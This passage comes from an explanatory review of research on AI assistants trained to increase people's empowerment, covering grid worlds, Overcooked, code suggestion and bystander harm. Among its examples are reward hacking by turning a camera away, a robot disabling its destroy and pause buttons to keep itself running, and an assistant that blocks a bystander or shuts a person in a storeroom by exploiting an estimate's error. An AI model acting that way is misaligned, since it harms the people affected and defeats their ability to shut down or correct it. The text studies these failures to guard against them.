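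In harder versions of the block grid, with 5 to 10 blocks, this assistant did much better than one trained with AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human cook was trained by behavioural cloning. The table gives average task scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random |
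|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to it, even though a different pot was nearly full. The scores come from the game, so the assistant can't have raised them just by exploiting errors in its networks. But the experiments don't compare the empowerment estimate with exact values, and no real people took part.

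Effective empowerment also has a weakness that a better network wouldn't fix. The information in a person's action can't exceed the uncertainty about that action, so someone who always walks straight to the kettle has zero effective empowerment at every step, however many other places they could have gone. An assistant could raise it to 1 bit by making them waver between two doors.

Myers and colleagues themselves warn of two dangers. The first is that an assistant that can restrict what it observes may be able to hack its reward. They don't say how, but a driver at a traffic light shows one possibility. As long as the assistant sees the light, it can predict whether the driver will stop or go, so the driver's behaviour carries no information. If the assistant turns its camera away, the same behaviour looks like a free choice worth up to 1 bit. The second danger is that people sometimes want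 fewer options. Having a child limits a family's choice of holidays, for example, but an assistant should not prevent people from having children for that reason.

### Writing only what is predictable

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. Such assistants often write long passages that contain a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The new assistant is supposed to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

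A language model π̂ stands in for the person. It reads a program up to a random point and computes the probability of the text that actually came next. The method then selects the longest continuation that stays below a threshold η:

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.5. The first four have a joint probability of 0.84, but adding the fifth lowers it to 0.42. The assistant is therefore trained to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

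A token's entropy sets an upper limit on empowerment, because the token can't carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy. Predictable text therefore gives the person little control, but so can text that is hard to predict. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess and make no difference to the program, and the assistant would still stop for it.

The method also measures one recorded choice instead of an average over possible choices. If programmers pick the first of two algorithms 90% of the time, the decision has an entropy of 0.47 bits. But when the recorded program uses the first algorithm, the method measures only 0.15 bits, so the assistant can learn to make that decision for the person.

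Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, wrote the training data, which were attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The untrained assistant served as its own likelihood model and was not given the problem descriptions. In the simulated tests, Gemma also played the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to 10 tokens.

The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 problems with the new version of Llama-3.1-8B as assistant, 7.0% with a version trained to write the next 20 tokens, and 6.4% with the untrained model. Across three assistant models, the average improvement over the 20-token baseline was about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and about 98% with a larger Llama model. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, which is higher than its tables support.

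Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people compared the new assistant with the untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the new assistant more, and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, though the result for relevance was not significant. They accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long.

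The human study included no fine-tuned baseline, so people may simply have preferred fewer and shorter interruptions. It also used η = 4, which lets a suggestion continue until its total probability falls to about 6%, a much looser standard than the 80% in the simulations. The results cover people's preferences and their use of suggestions, but not whether they solved more problems.

The likelihood estimate only selected passages from existing programs, which the assistant learned to reproduce. The assistant could inherit the estimate's mistakes, but it had no way to search for new ones because nothing scored the text it wrote. Rewarding it directly for likely text would remove this protection and might lead to the repetition seen in language models rewarded for their own confidence.

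### Harm to a bystander

All these assistants serve one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its 5 × 5 grids, a user and a bystander each walk to goals while an assistant moves boxes. The assistant is trained by reinforcement learning, with the user's empowerment as its only reward. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if the assistant leaves them with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would.

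The experiments covered 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and compared this assistant with one that pursued the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
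| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because moving it didn't help the user. The second case counts as harm only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

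The objective is the main cause, because even an exact measure of the user's empowerment would leave out the bystander. The system used no learned network. It estimated the user's empowerment from three-step simulations, in which the user took each possible first action and everyone then moved at random. In the experiment itself, the simulated people walked towards goals, so the estimate is imperfect, and its errors may have changed the rates. Suppose that moving a box gives the user four exits instead of three and leaves the bystander with one instead of four. The user gains 0.42 bits and the bystander loses 2, but the assistant's reward includes only the user's gain.

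A further experiment supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues changed the assistant's objective to the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward.

A sum still allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that limits this exchange:

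P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

Here I_h is the power of person h in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful people. With ξ = 1, P is 0 when two people have 1 bit each. If one of them loses that bit, P is negative however much the other gains.

### Four rooms, a lamp and a storeroom

An assistant can increase the wrong kind of control even when it has only one person to consider. Suppose a person can enter any of four rooms, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment, and the assistant has time for one improvement. It can unlock four more rooms, which raises their empowerment to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Or it can install a lamp with sixteen colours. The person can then either enter one of the four rooms or set one of the colours, which makes 20 possible outcomes and raises their empowerment to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

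The assistant installs the lamp, although most people would rather have the rooms. Its estimate of the person's empowerment is exactly right, so the fault is an objective gap. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward, but they assume that the person's possible goals favour no state over another. The lamp would be a sensible choice under that assumption, because a shade of green would be as likely to matter to the person as a bedroom.

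An assistant that maximises effective empowerment avoids the lamp if the person would ignore it, because unused colours add no information. But this protection is limited. Suppose the person would use all eight rooms equally often without the lamp. With it, they would spread their room choices evenly among the four rooms and their colour choices evenly among the colours. The lamp then scores higher if colours make up more than about 17% of all their choices. The assistant also has to predict that share before the lamp is there.

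Heitzig and Potham replace empowerment with a count of the goals a person can reach, which gives less weight to unreliable ones:

I_h = log₂ Σ C_g²

C_g is the probability that the person achieves goal g when they try, with a discount for delay. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a robot was trained in a small grid on an earlier version of this measure. It fetched a key, unlocked a door for the person and stepped aside. Its value estimates came from a table with one entry per state, which, unlike a neural network, doesn't extrapolate.

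The measure accounts for human error. A longer menu makes mistakes more likely, so adding options can reduce a person's power. An assistant that maximises empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible. The next table applies both measures to the example, ignoring delay. The hasty person is about 7 times as likely to pick the intended option as any other single option, and the careful person is about 20 times as likely.

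| Assistant's action | Empowerment | Goal measure, hasty person | Goal measure, careful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| Unlock four rooms | 3.00 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| Install the lamp | 4.32 | 0.65 | 2.40 |

The new measure favours the rooms for the hasty person, but it again favours the lamp for the careful one because it counts every colour as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham note that the sum could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them. That would stop the measure from favouring the lamp, but the assistant would again have to guess the person's goals.

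Their measure can also give an assistant a reason to protect itself. In one worked example, a robot has a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently remove help the person relies on. If the person relies on that help too heavily, the robot disables the pause button as well.

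Now suppose a learned critic estimates empowerment in the house, and the assistant can also lead the person into a storeroom whose door can't be opened from inside. The person can do nothing there, so their true empowerment is zero. The critic's training data has no examples of anyone in the storeroom, so it extrapolates from other rooms and outputs 5 bits. The assistant now prefers the storeroom to the lamp. This time the fault is an estimation gap, so with a perfect critic the assistant would go back to installing the lamp.

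A co-trained critic could correct this mistake, but collecting the data would do more harm than when an agent tests its own skills, because a person has to be shut in the storeroom.

Heitzig and Potham recommend that an assistant choose higher-scoring actions with higher probability rather than fully maximising their measure, because the assistant's model of the world may be wrong and the measure may miss important aspects of power. Under one such rule, applied to the exact empowerment figures, the probabilities of doing nothing, unlocking the rooms and installing the lamp are in the ratio 4:8:20, so the assistant would still install the lamp 62.5% of the time.

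The storeroom example is hypothetical. None of these studies documents an assistant that exploited errors in a learned estimate of a person's empowerment, but they offered few opportunities to observe this. Of the systems that estimated empowerment with a neural network, only two optimised against the estimate, the interface with a linear formula and the Overcooked assistant with simulated people. Neither study checked whether the network overestimated empowerment in the situations that its system came to prefer. In a small grid, researchers could check this by computing the person's exact empowerment in the states where a trained assistant spends its time.
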